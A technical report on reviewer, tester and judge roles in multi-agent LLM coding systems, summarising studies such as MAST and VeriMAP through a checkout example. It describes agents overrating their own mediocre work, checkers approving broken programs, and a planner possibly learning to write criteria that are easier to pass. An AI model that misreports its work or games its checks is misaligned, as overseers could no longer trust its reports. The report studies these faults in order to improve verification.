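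Anthropic has since developed a design with three agents, a planner, a generator and an evaluator, for building complete web applications over several hours. Its designer first had to turn questions such as whether a design is good into criteria an agent could grade. According to a summary of that work, *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications*, agents consistently overrated their own mediocre work, so a separate evaluator, tuned to be sceptical, does the grading. The evaluator operates the running application through Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser. This checks much more than error messages do, and could expose the wrong total in the checkout. The evaluator might still miss the English receipt, because the planner expands the user's short request into a detailed specification before the other agents start and could leave the language out.

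### Adding a reviewer to newer models

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of a reviewer role. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote a solution to 116 programming-contest problems of medium or high difficulty. One of the two models then reviewed each draft. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run anything, and it had to return a final program. Hidden tests scored every program before and after review.

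| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failing drafts repaired | Passing drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

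The reviewer role helped one writer model a great deal, but it either made no difference to the other, Claude Opus 4.7, or made its results worse. Only ten of Claude Opus 4.7's drafts needed repair, while more than a hundred already worked and could only be left alone or broken. As reviewer, GPT-5.5 repaired three drafts but broke 12% of the working ones, a net loss. In one case, it replaced a working solution with a different approach that failed the hidden tests.

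Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 4.7 already checks more of its work while writing, since it took 86 seconds per problem, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. They also note that their instructions gave the reviewer no separate step for deciding whether a draft needed any change, which may have encouraged rewriting. In one repair, the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had prevented the scoring program from reading the solution.

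The reviewers in this experiment saw the full original problem, and each solution was a single file with nothing to merge. A reviewer in a system of several workers often has neither advantage. However, these reviewers could not run the code, and one that could might do better.

An ablation in *MACGen* (2026) measured how adding a reviewer affects whether code works and whether it is secure, using GPT-4o, an older model, on a benchmark that tests both. When the system had no other specialised agents, the reviewer raised the share of secure programs from 53.91% to 71.17%, but the share that worked stayed at 80.67%. In three more pairs of configurations that differed only in the reviewer, the share of working programs did not rise by as much as one percentage point. This reviewer would therefore have given almost no help to a user whose program lacked a function.

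### Adding or removing a tester

Ablations that remove a tester or an independent judge show much larger effects. In *TraceDev* (2026), which used DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate fell to 13.9% without the tester. In *MASTA* (2026), agents using Qwen 3.5-plus write formal models of security protocols, and a separate agent, the Arbiter, evaluates their work. When each agent evaluated itself instead, average correctness fell by 0.486, and three of the five underlying scores dropped to zero. But the Arbiter also decides which agent should repair a fault, so removing it took away the system's scheduling as well as its judge. The test covered only five protocols, and *MASTA* treats the differences as descriptive.

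*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) has the most carefully designed tester role. The study used 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which calculates how structures deform by dividing them into small pieces. It first examined 249 wrong programs submitted by single agents, most of which had passed the agents' own checks. Language-model judges found that in 28.5% of these cases, the agent's tests contained the same error as its code.

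Hamdi and colleagues also found that writing code and testing it are different skills. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the best code, with 87.1% of its programs correct on a single attempt, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best tests, with 82.6% meeting that standard.

They then paired these two models as coder and tester, trying each model in both roles. The tester writes its tests from the task specification. It can run the coder's program but, unlike MetaGPT's QA Engineer, can't read the source code. It keeps its tests and reruns them on every new version. The coder receives written comments and the names of the failing tests, but not the tests themselves, which makes it harder to write code that merely passes them. Only the tester can approve a submission, and only when every test passes, which makes it a gate rather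 than an adviser in the terms of Meiklejohn's survey.

In its best results, this design had an estimated 97.6% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and an 88.8% chance of succeeding in all three. Claude Opus 5, the single agent most likely to succeed at least once, scored 96.5% and 77.1%. No single agent scored above 78.8% for succeeding in all three. The design therefore mainly improves reliability, which matters to an orchestrator that usually receives one attempt and has no correct answer to compare it with.

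Hamdi and colleagues call this experiment exploratory. They didn't run Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra as single agents that could execute and revise their code, so part of the improvement may come from stronger models rather than the separate tester. Their specifications also state the formulas, inputs and expected behaviour in detail. A tester with only a shop owner's one-sentence request would have to work out what counts as correct.

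## What did the study of failed multi-agent runs find about these roles?

Most of the results for ChatDev and MetaGPT come from the teams that built them. These results show how often the programs ran or how people rated them, but not what went wrong inside the runs. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected the logs of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, and recorded the faults in each run. The runs cover programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. Most of the models are from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the results are a poor guide to how often current agents make each mistake.

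### Fourteen kinds of fault

Cemri and colleagues used a method known as grounded theory. Their annotators read 150 logs, described what had gone wrong, and grouped the descriptions into categories, rather than starting from a list of expected faults. The logs in an early batch averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three categories. A language model then labelled the whole collection, marking each mode as present or absent in each run.

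| Category | Failure mode | Share of all faults |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| System design | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| System design | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
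| Misalignment between agents | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information | 0.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Premature termination | 6.2% |
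| Verification | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Verification | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

Premature termination means a run ends before the agents have met the objective. In the checkout example, the orchestrator might declare the job finished before the receipt worker has reported. Verification is incomplete if, for example, a tester tries the checkout only without a discount code. It is incorrect if the tester enters a code, sees a total of minus 450 euros, and approves the program anyway.

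The percentages add up to 100 because they are shares of all the faults found, not of runs. Verification faults make up 23.5% of the total, but checking didn't necessarily go wrong in 23.5% of runs, since one run can have several faults and another none. If runs averaged two faults each, incorrect verification, at 9.1% of all faults, would occur in about 18% of runs. If they averaged four, it would occur in about 36%.

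The shares also depend on how many runs each framework contributed, because the frameworks tend to fail in different ways. For example, AppWorld's runs often ended too early, while OpenManus tended to repeat steps. But the verification share changed little as the collection grew. It was 21.3% in an earlier version of the study, based on about 200 runs.

Better checking could prevent more than a quarter of the faults, because a good final check could catch many that MAST files under another category. In one case, a user asked ChatDev for a version of the word-guessing game Wordle with a new word each day, and the program drew its words from a short fixed list. When the request explicitly ruled out a fixed word bank, ChatDev still used one. MAST classes this as disobeying the task specification, but a checker that compared the program with each phrase of the user's request could have found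 it.

### How well the annotators agreed

It takes judgement to decide whether a long log shows incorrect verification or some other fault. Cemri and colleagues therefore measured how well annotators agreed, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa. It corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high, since 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. However, the released records of this exercise cover only 19 runs, and the annotators revised the taxonomy between rounds, from 18 modes to 17 and finally to 14. The 0.88 therefore measures agreement within a small group who had worked out the definitions together. Outsiders who only read the definitions might agree less.

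OpenAI's o1, the model that labelled the full collection, made the same decision as the humans 94% of the time. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. Chance agreement is high here because most failure modes are absent from most runs, so two annotators can agree often just by marking very little. If each marked 15% of the boxes at random, they would agree about 74.5% of the time. Raw agreement of 94% would then give a kappa of (0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or roughly 0.76.

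The model missed about 23% of the faults in the human labels, and about 17% of the faults it marked were wrong by the same standard. Its labels are accurate enough to show that verification faults are common, but the gap between 8.2% for missing or incomplete verification and 9.1% for incorrect verification doesn't deserve much weight, especially since an annotator can easily confuse the two.

### The chess program that ignored the rules

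Cemri and colleagues found that checking agents often stopped at superficial tests, such as whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, even when their prompts asked for thorough verification. In one task, ChatDev wrote a two-player chess game that compiled and went through its review phases but did not enforce the rules of chess.

The reviewer never saw the language requirement in the checkout, but in the chess task, the word "chess" made the requirement plain. The user didn't need to list the rules, because a language model can readily explain how a rook moves. But no agent used that knowledge to test the program, for example by checking that it rejected a diagonal rook move.

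ChatDev's tester was unlikely to expose the fault either, because it works from error messages and accepting an illegal move doesn't produce one. Cemri and colleagues recommend checking at several levels, from whether the code runs to whether it does what the user wanted, and using outside knowledge such as the rules of the game.

### Changing how a ChatDev run ends

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev. Using GPT-4o, they compared the original system with two modified versions on 32 programming tasks, which ranged from a body-mass-index calculator to the chess game.

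The first modification gave the agents better role prompts. In some runs, the agent playing the chief product officer had ended its discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the constraints. The new prompts allowed only the senior agent in a conversation to end it. They also told the checking roles to look for edge cases specific to the task.

ChatDev normally moves through its phases in one direction. The second modification let work go back for another round and ended the run only when the agent playing the chief technology officer (CTO) confirmed that all reviews were satisfied. A limit on the number of rounds prevented endless loops.

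The researchers ran all three versions on HumanEval as well, the collection of short programming problems that MetaGPT's designers had used.

| Version of ChatDev | Success on the 32 tasks | Number of tasks | Success on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 8 | 89.6% |
| Better role prompts | 34.4% | 11 | 90.3% |
| Ends only after the CTO's confirmation | 40.6% | 13 | 91.5% |

The rise from 25.0% to 40.6% amounts to only five more working programs. In the most favourable case, the second version solved the same eight tasks as the original and five others. If the change had no real effect, each of those five differences would be a coin toss. Five tosses all land on the same side once in 16 attempts, so even this result would narrowly miss the usual threshold of one in 20 for statistical significance. The three extra tasks from better prompts are weaker evidence.

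The baseline also varies. Cemri and colleagues elsewhere report a 33.33% success rate for ChatDev on this benchmark. No whole number of successes out of 32 gives that percentage, so it presumably comes from a different version of the task set. Still, the gap between the two baselines is nearly as large as the gain from better prompts.

On HumanEval, the second modification added just under two percentage points, or about three of the 164 problems. The original version already solved nearly 90%, which left little room for improvement. Each problem also requires only one short function, so checking whether a whole program meets its purpose adds little.

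### What caused the gain from the CTO's confirmation

The paper's main text describes the second modification as a check of the high-level task objective, but the appendix describes it as a new topology, meaning a new pattern for passing work between agents. The two descriptions suggest different reasons for the five extra successes.

If the objective check made the difference, an agent compared the program with the user's request and caught faults the reviewers had missed. That would be direct evidence for the kind of final check this report covers.

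If the new topology made the difference, it may have done so by giving the programmer more chances to fix the code, which could help even if the CTO had no idea what the user wanted. According to the appendix, the CTO confirms that all reviews are satisfied, which is different from confirming that the code meets the user's request. If no reviewer had mentioned the rules of chess, the CTO could approve the broken game because every review comment had been addressed.

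*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, a later article by Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), whose team includes Cemri, gives a third description. It reports that manual interventions such as prompt engineering achieved at most about 15.6% in the original study. But the gain of 15.6 percentage points came from the second modification, while better prompts alone added 9.4 points. The article also reports improvements of up to 53% from structural changes, such as an agent that summarises the state of the work for the others or a program that enforces when to stop. It gives no task counts for the 53%, so that figure is hard to compare with the ChatDev results.

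Testing two more versions of ChatDev would help to separate the explanations. One would allow the same number of rounds without requiring anyone's approval, and the other would check the program against the request once, without allowing more rounds. Cemri and colleagues report neither. Their results tentatively support the modification as a whole, but can't show how much of the gain came from checking the goal.

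Even the best version failed on 19 of the 32 tasks. In each of these runs, either the CTO approved a program that didn't work (a false acceptance) or the process reached its limit on rounds. The success rates don't distinguish between the two. The difference matters to users because an orchestrator can report that it ran out of rounds, but after a false acceptance it will present the broken program as finished.

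### A verifier that alone could end the run

The second set of experiments used AG2, a general framework for conversations between agents. In the original setup, a student agent and an assistant agent solve math problems together, and the assistant can run Python code. Cemri and colleagues tested it on 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a set of school-level word problems with variations designed to make models err.

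They again tried two changes. One kept the two agents but gave them a clearer prompt with a section on verifying the answer. The other replaced them with three specialists. A problem solver reasoned without tools, a coder wrote and ran Python code, and a verifier reviewed the discussion and either confirmed the answer or asked for more debate. Only the verifier could end the conversation.

| Version of AG2 | Correct with GPT-4 | Correct with GPT-4o |
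|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Clearer prompt with a verification section | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Three specialists, with the verifier ending the run | 85.50% | 88.83% |

With GPT-4, the three specialists improved the result by only 0.75 percentage points. The p-value was 0.4, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 40% of the time if the change had no effect. With GPT-4o, the same design added 4.6 points, with a p-value of 0.03. The verifier had the same power to block a bad answer in both cases, so that power was not enough by itself, and the benefit depended on the model.

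The clearer prompt worked at least as well as the design with a verifier, for both models. This is some evidence against the view that checking needs a separate agent. It doesn't contradict the gains that Hamdi and colleagues found with a separate tester, because the designs differ too much. Their tester ran its own tests on code it could not read, while AG2's verifier mainly read a discussion in which the solver and the coder had already argued for an answer. A mathematics problem also has one short answer and comes with its full wording, so the experiment didn't test what happens to requirements that are lost when an orchestrator divides the work.

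The three-specialist version is hard to interpret for the same reason as the second ChatDev modification. It added a verifier, but it also separated reasoning from coding and changed how the conversation ended, and any of these changes could have helped or hurt.

### Why a count of verification faults can mislead

The taxonomy is not a list of causes, and a verification fault in a failed run did not necessarily cause the failure. A poor check does no harm when the work is already right. For example, if a reviewer approves a correct checkout without running it, the review was poor but the customer still gets a working checkout.

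Incorrect verification is more common in failed runs, but many runs succeed despite it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied the MAST labels to newer models, found it in 14% to 50% of successful runs, depending on the model, compared with 66% to 94% of failed ones.

The comparison between MetaGPT and ChatDev suggests the same thing. MetaGPT's runs had 1.56 times as many verification faults as ChatDev's, but fewer faults in the other two categories. ChatDev's separate review and testing phases and MetaGPT's fixed documents may explain these differences, but the two frameworks differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either choice.

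It also can't show which framework serves a user better. Suppose one system produces faulty drafts 10% of the time and its checker misses half of them. Another produces faulty drafts 40% of the time and its checker misses a fifth. The first has the worse checker, but it delivers faulty work in 5% of runs, compared with 8% for the second.

MAST may also fit some newer systems less well. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which studies agents that act for different people and keep private information, points out that MAST came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of MAST's failure modes (repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations) require a shared process and don't arise when each agent holds its own context. The paper adds "delegation without integration" as a separate mode and reports it in both kinds of system.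 The nearest MAST equivalent is ignoring another agent's input, which made up only 1.9% of the faults Cemri and colleagues counted.

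## Do judge agents at handoffs catch results that will not serve the plan?

In the modified ChatDev, the CTO agent gave its verdict only after a full round of coding and review. A judge at a handoff acts earlier, reading one worker's output before the next worker builds on it. The problems it can catch depend on what it compares the output with. A general judge checks the output against the worker's instruction. In the other main design, the planner writes acceptance criteria for each subtask before any work starts, and the judge checks the output against those criteria.

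*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) introduces VeriMAP, a system built around criteria the planner writes, and compares it with a general judge and with no judge.

### How VeriMAP checks each handoff

VeriMAP's planner turns the user's task into a graph of subtasks, in which an arrow between two subtasks means that one depends on the other's result. Each subtask has an instruction, named inputs and outputs, and a set of criteria. The names have to match across the graph, so a worker receives a labelled value from the previous worker instead of searching for it in a paragraph of text.

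The planner writes some criteria as short Python tests that a program runs on the output. It writes others as plain-language instructions to a model judge, such as checking that a summary mentions certain terms.

A coordinating program then works through the graph in order. It gives each worker its instruction and inputs and checks the output against every criterion. If the output fails any criterion, the worker gets the error message or the judge's explanation and tries again, with three attempts by default. If the last attempt also fails, the planner receives the failed plan with a record of what went wrong and writes a new one, and the work restarts from the beginning. By default, the system reports failure after five iterations of this outer loop. If every node passes, the user receives the output of the node that the planner marked as final.

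### Criteria for the discount worker

In the checkout example, a planner of this kind might call the discount worker's output `discount_eur` and list the same name among the total worker's inputs. Its criteria for the discount worker could be:

| Criterion | Form |
|---|---|
| The program returns a number called `discount_eur` | Python |
| For a signed-in customer and a code worth five euros, the number is 5.00 | Python |
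| For a customer who has not signed in, the program gives no discount | Python |
| If the order already has a code, the program refuses a second one | Python |
| The refusal message tells the customer why the code was refused | Plain language |

The worker that counted in cents would return 500, fail the second criterion and learn what value the test expected. A general judge would probably accept the 500, because the instruction was to return the amount to take off, and 500 cents is that amount.

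The second criterion works only because the planner specified a unit. VeriMAP's design encourages this by requiring the planner to name a value and write a test for it, which makes it harder to leave the unit unspecified.

### Accuracy with GPT-4.1 as planner

In Xu and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4.1 planned, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did the subtasks and acted as judge. Both models are several generations old. MultiHopRAG contains questions that require evidence from several news articles. HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard test programming, GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and Olympiads contains competition mathematics. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system solved.

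| System | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o-mini agent | 61.2 | 81.1 | 27.0 | 90.0 | 25.0 |
| One GPT-4.1 agent | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Several agents, no judge | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Several agents, general judge | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| Several agents, planner-written criteria | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |

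Adding a general judge improved results on every benchmark except BigCodeBench-Hard, where it made no difference. Planner-written criteria added about 12 more points on BigCodeBench-Hard and Olympiads, but less than one on MultiHopRAG. The form of the criteria may explain this difference. VeriMAP ran about 14 Python checks per task on BigCodeBench-Hard, while nearly all its checks on MultiHopRAG were in plain language, so both systems relied on GPT-4o-mini's judgment there.

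Some of the benefit of judges comes from repairing damage caused by dividing the work. On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini solved 90.0% of the problems alone, but only 57.2% when it worked on pieces of a plan without a judge. Adding the general judge raised this to 87.0%, still below what the model achieved alone.

The single GPT-4.1 agent is harder to beat. On Olympiads it solved 40.8%, against 41.2% for VeriMAP, a difference of two problems in 500. On BigCodeBench-Hard, VeriMAP solved three more of the 74 test problems than the single agent did. Someone who already has access to GPT-4.1 would gain little on these tasks from having it plan for a weaker model, and VeriMAP generally cost more to run.

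The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria either. Xu and colleagues turned off the fixed formats and named values in the version without a judge, and they describe the general-judge version as the same system with a judge added. VeriMAP's advantage may therefore come partly from its cleaner handoffs.

### How many wrong results passed

Xu and colleagues also report how often each design wrongly accepted or rejected a result, in percent.

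| Benchmark | General judge: false acceptance | General judge: false rejection | Planner's criteria: false acceptance | Planner's criteria: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | 18.8 | 14.2 | 21.2 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval | 13.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 18.6 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 71.6 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 21.6 |
| GSM8K | 12.8 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Olympiads | 65.4 | 1.4 | 55.4 | 1.0 |

The paper doesn't state what these percentages are shares of. Most of them make sense as shares of all tasks, though the general judge's HumanEval figure doesn't quite fit. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the system with the general judge solved 28.4% of tasks and falsely accepted 71.6%. These add up to 100%, so the general judge apparently approved every wrong program. That would explain why it didn't improve accuracy there, since a worker redoes only what a judge sends back.

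Planner-written criteria were much stricter on programming tasks, cutting false acceptances on BigCodeBench-Hard by two thirds but also rejecting correct work on more than a fifth of tasks. They remained lax on Olympiads. If the figures are shares of all tasks, VeriMAP approved wrong answers to 55.4% of the Olympiads problems and solved 41.2%, so most of the answers it approved were wrong.

One Olympiads problem shows how a good criterion can help. The task is to determine whether some value of x is never a solution of (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0, whatever the value of a. The workers in both systems rearranged the equation into a fraction equal to a and looked for values of x that make the denominator zero, which gave 2 and −2. But at −2 the numerator is also zero and the original equation holds for every a, so only 2 is correct.

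The general judge had only the preceding step's result to check against and approved both values. VeriMAP's plan also passed the first step's result to the step being checked, and a Python criterion caught the error. The worker got it right on the next attempt. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that having to write criteria leads to better plans, although a single case is weak evidence.

### Reversals with other planners

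When o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 was the planner, the general judge did better than planner-written criteria on MultiHopRAG. The workers still ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the single agent in each row ran on the planner's model.

| Planner | One agent | No judge | General judge | Planner-written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| o3 | 31.8% | 52.0% | 65.8% | 55.8% |
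| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% | 74.2% | 79.0% | 64.6% |

With Claude Sonnet 4, using the planner's criteria gave worse results than using no judge. The experiment doesn't show why, but one possible reason is that VeriMAP rejects an output if it fails any single criterion. If there are seven plain-language checks and each independently rejects 3% of correct answers, about 19% of correct answers will fail at least one.

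On Olympiads, planner-written criteria outscored the general judge with both planners, by 68.4% to 56.9% with o3 and 47.7% to 38.1% with Claude Sonnet 4. With o3, VeriMAP also beat the single agent on Olympiads by 9.8 points. VeriMAP's lead over the single GPT-4.1 agent on MultiHopRAG was also 9.8 points.

Xu and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to prefer plans that had ended in a verified success over plans that had failed verification. Accuracy rose from 41.2% to 44.9% on Olympiads but fell from 78.2% to 64.8% on MultiHopRAG. A planner trained this way could learn to write criteria that are easier to pass, though nobody has tested whether that happened here.

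### Requirements that the planner leaves out

VeriMAP normally hides the user's overall task from its workers so that each can concentrate on a small job. The judges apply the planner's criteria. If the planner overlooks the language of the receipt, neither the worker nor the judge has any reason to check it. The planner rereads the user's task only if a criterion fails and it has to write a new plan. VeriMAP has no separate step that compares the final output with the user's task.

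The language requirement could still reach the worker or the judge in two ways. The planner may list the user's raw task as an input to any subtask, so a receipt worker given that input could see the requirement. The judge's prompt also has a field described as the original task input. But the same prompt tells the judge to focus strictly on the stated requirement, so even a judge that noticed the wrong language would have grounds to approve the receipt.

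In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm an incomplete list of requirements does. In their experiment, only the orchestrator reads the request, which contains two mandatory requirements among background sentences and a withdrawn draft that resembles a rule. The orchestrator writes a list of requirements for two workers and a merging agent, which chooses the final values of three settings. The check comes after the merge, but it relies on the orchestrator's list, just as VeriMAP's judges rely on the planner's criteria.

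The study also covered several kinds of attack, but the figures below come from 48 synthetic tasks without an attacker, with the small model Qwen3-8B in every role. In the versions with a check, the merging agent could repair a rejected decision once. If the new decision also failed the check, the system took no action.

| Check on the decision | Met every requirement | Violated a requirement | No decision |
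|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Model judge with the orchestrator's list | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Coded conditions from the orchestrator's list | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| Coded conditions from a correct list | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

Both checks based on the orchestrator's list prevented most violations, but mainly by stopping the system from acting. Neither increased the share of correct decisions. When Chen and colleagues substituted a correct list, the violations disappeared, so the ones that got past the coded conditions came from errors in the orchestrator's list. The orchestrator's lists included 85% of the requirements, and about three in ten of their entries did not match a real requirement.

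With two other models, the coded conditions did slightly worse than no check. Violations rose from 2.8% to 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and from 8.3% to 16.7% with gemma-4-12b. Each increase is only three tasks out of 36, which could be chance. Another possibility is that models that already follow a requirement well in ordinary language may follow it less well when the orchestrator has to turn it into a formal condition.

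A handoff can also weaken a requirement without dropping it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which one agent had correctly found an unresolved problem that should block an action. They varied how the handoff presented the problem to the next agent. The problem always remained a blocker when the next agent received it directly. Compressing the handoff or absorbing the problem into a plan repeatedly turned it into a caveat that the next agent could mention and then set aside. A judge that only checks whether the handoff mentions the problem would approve it.

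### The same limit in newer designs

In several systems from 2026, the judge receives the user's task through the planner's account of it. In *Meta-Agent* (2026), the planner writes a contract and verification criteria for every agent. In one coding example, a specification analyst reads the raw input first. Two other agents then choose a method and write the code from the analyst's specification, and a verifier audits the code against the earlier agents' outputs. If the analyst misreads the input, the programmer and the verifier are both likely to work from that mistake.

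*Kaer* (2026), a security-focused design, hides the overall task and the full plan from its workers. When a subtask fails, the planner may change only the unfinished part of the plan, and the outputs of completed subtasks stay as they are. VeriMAP instead discards everything and starts again, which wastes work but gives it another chance to correct an output that passed by mistake.

Formal proof doesn't remove the problem either. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that proves properties of a plan before it runs. For example, one rule lets an agent cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. The system rejects a plan that breaks a rule and identifies the rule. When one plan calls another, the proof of the outer plan relies only on the inner plan's contract, which states what must be true before the inner plan starts and what it guarantees afterwards.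 This keeps the proofs manageable, but they can't cover a requirement that the contract omits.

Another agent could review the plan before work begins, but *Lean4Agent* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It tested GPT-5.5 as a judge of agent workflow descriptions. On tasks about understanding papers, GPT-5.5 largely agreed with a formal check. On software tasks, its judgments had little relation to how well the workflows performed, and it often missed information that passed between steps without being stated. An unstated currency unit is an example of such information.

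### Judges that see more than the criteria

*Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2025) describes ProcLLM, a system that lets whoever writes the procedure choose which files the judge reads at each step. In the paper's simplified example, a worker chooses a departing flight and records it in a notes file. The judge receives the notes, the problem specification and the user's request, and must confirm that the notes give the flight number and cost and that the flight fits the user's route, date and preferences.

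If the judge saw only the notes, the one file this step is meant to change, it could confirm that they included a flight but not that the date was right. Because it also sees the request, it can check the date against it. But the example doesn't give the judge the output of the flight search, so an invented flight number with a plausible price could still pass.

On 43 travel requests, GPT-oss-120b with a handwritten procedure found a correct departing flight 81.4% of the time, both flights 60.5% of the time, and both flights and a hotel 39.5% of the time. Without the procedure, it never found a correct departing flight. Workers could call the judge in either case, so these results show the value of the procedure, not of the judge or its choice of files.

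*StructAgent* (2026), a system for agents that operate a graphical interface, shows its step judge the whole task along with the current subgoal and expected result. The judge also sees the worker's actions and screenshots from before and after them. The planner may declare the task done only when the system has verified every required outcome, no subgoals remain, and the record doesn't contradict what is on the screen. Because the judge sees the whole task, it could notice a missing requirement that the subgoal omits.

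However, access to the user's goal can make a judge more disruptive. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) added a supervisor, the small model Qwen3-8B, to a team of five agents that search for answers to questions. At each handoff, the supervisor read the user's question and the message, and could attach advice or send the message back. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

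| Supervisor | Average F1 | Interventions per question | Agent turns per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 0 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, intervening at every handoff | 35.3 | 10.2 | 24.1 |
| Trained, intervening at every handoff | 47.8 | 6.0 | 11.9 |

The untrained supervisor lowered the score by about seven points and more than doubled the work. Even when it intervened at only about a quarter of the turns, the score fell by one point. Shen and colleagues describe a common fault in such teams, where a verifier keeps rejecting answers that already meet the goal until the revised answer no longer does.

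The supervisor was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded interventions that led to better final answers than leaving the agents alone. The trained version raised the score by about five points. Most of the gain came from questions that require several pieces of evidence. On two of the three sets of simpler questions, the trained supervisor still did worse than no supervisor.

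## What does a check on the merged result catch that checks on the parts cannot?

Some faults arise only when the parts are combined into one program or report, so a judge at a handoff checks too early to catch them.

### Faults that exist only in the combination

The checkout's total is wrong because of a mismatched interface between parts. Parts can also be based on contradictory assumptions, duplicate or overwrite each other, or leave some of the needed work undone.

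| Fault | How it could arise in the checkout | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched interface | The discount program returns 500 cents, and the total program reads 500 euros | A total of minus 450 |
| Contradictory assumptions | The discount program treats a single-use code as spent once the customer enters it, but the total program looks the code up again whenever the page reloads | The discount disappears after a reload |
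| Duplicated work | The total and receipt programs each calculate the amount due, but only one subtracts the discount | A payment of 45 euros and a receipt for 50 |
| Overwritten work | The discount and receipt workers both edit the shop's settings file, and the second to save erases the first one's change | An error for every discount code |
| Gap between assignments | The orchestrator asks nobody to translate the receipt | A receipt in English |

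The problem with the single-use code is harder to catch early than the one with the currency unit. The two programs can use the same names, types and units but differ on when a code counts as used, which few interface definitions would specify. The English receipt is a partial exception, since a coverage check on the plan could catch that problem before the merge.

Written reports have similar faults. Two workers may each give a well-sourced figure for a company's market share, one for last year with online sales and one for this year without them. The merged report could then present the difference as a decline.

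### Running the merged checkout

A test of the merged checkout would sign in as a customer, put 50 euros of goods in the basket, enter the five-euro code and read the total. The total should be 45 euros but is minus 450. No worker could have run this test on its own part, because the number 500 causes an error only when the program that calculates the total receives it.

The test still has to be specific. A test purchase without a code would pass, and so would a test that only checks whether the total falls when the customer enters a code, since minus 450 is less than 50.

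A failed test of the merged program also doesn't show which part is wrong. The orchestrator has to look at the value passed between the discount and total programs and choose one unit for both. If it forwards the error to both workers, the discount worker may switch to euros while the total worker starts dividing by 100. The merged program would then subtract 5 cents instead of 5 euros and show 49.95, a wrong total that is much easier to overlook.

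### The merge-and-check procedure

In general form, the stage has six steps:

1. Merge the parts into the form the user will receive.
2. Run the merged program, or read the merged report, against conditions for the whole.
3. List every unmet condition, with the evidence for it.
4. Give each one to a worker if the repair lies within one part, or to the planner if it needs a new subtask or a decision that affects several parts.
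5. Merge again and repeat the check, including any conditions that the repair could have broken.
6. Stop when every condition holds or a stated limit runs out, and tell the user which of the two happened.

*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do office and professional work, makes the same distinction as the fourth step. A local defect calls for a local repair and a recheck, but a changed prerequisite calls for a revised plan and a new check of everything that depends on it. If the orchestrator decides that the whole checkout should count in cents, the receipt program may start printing "4500 euros", even though it printed the correct amount before.

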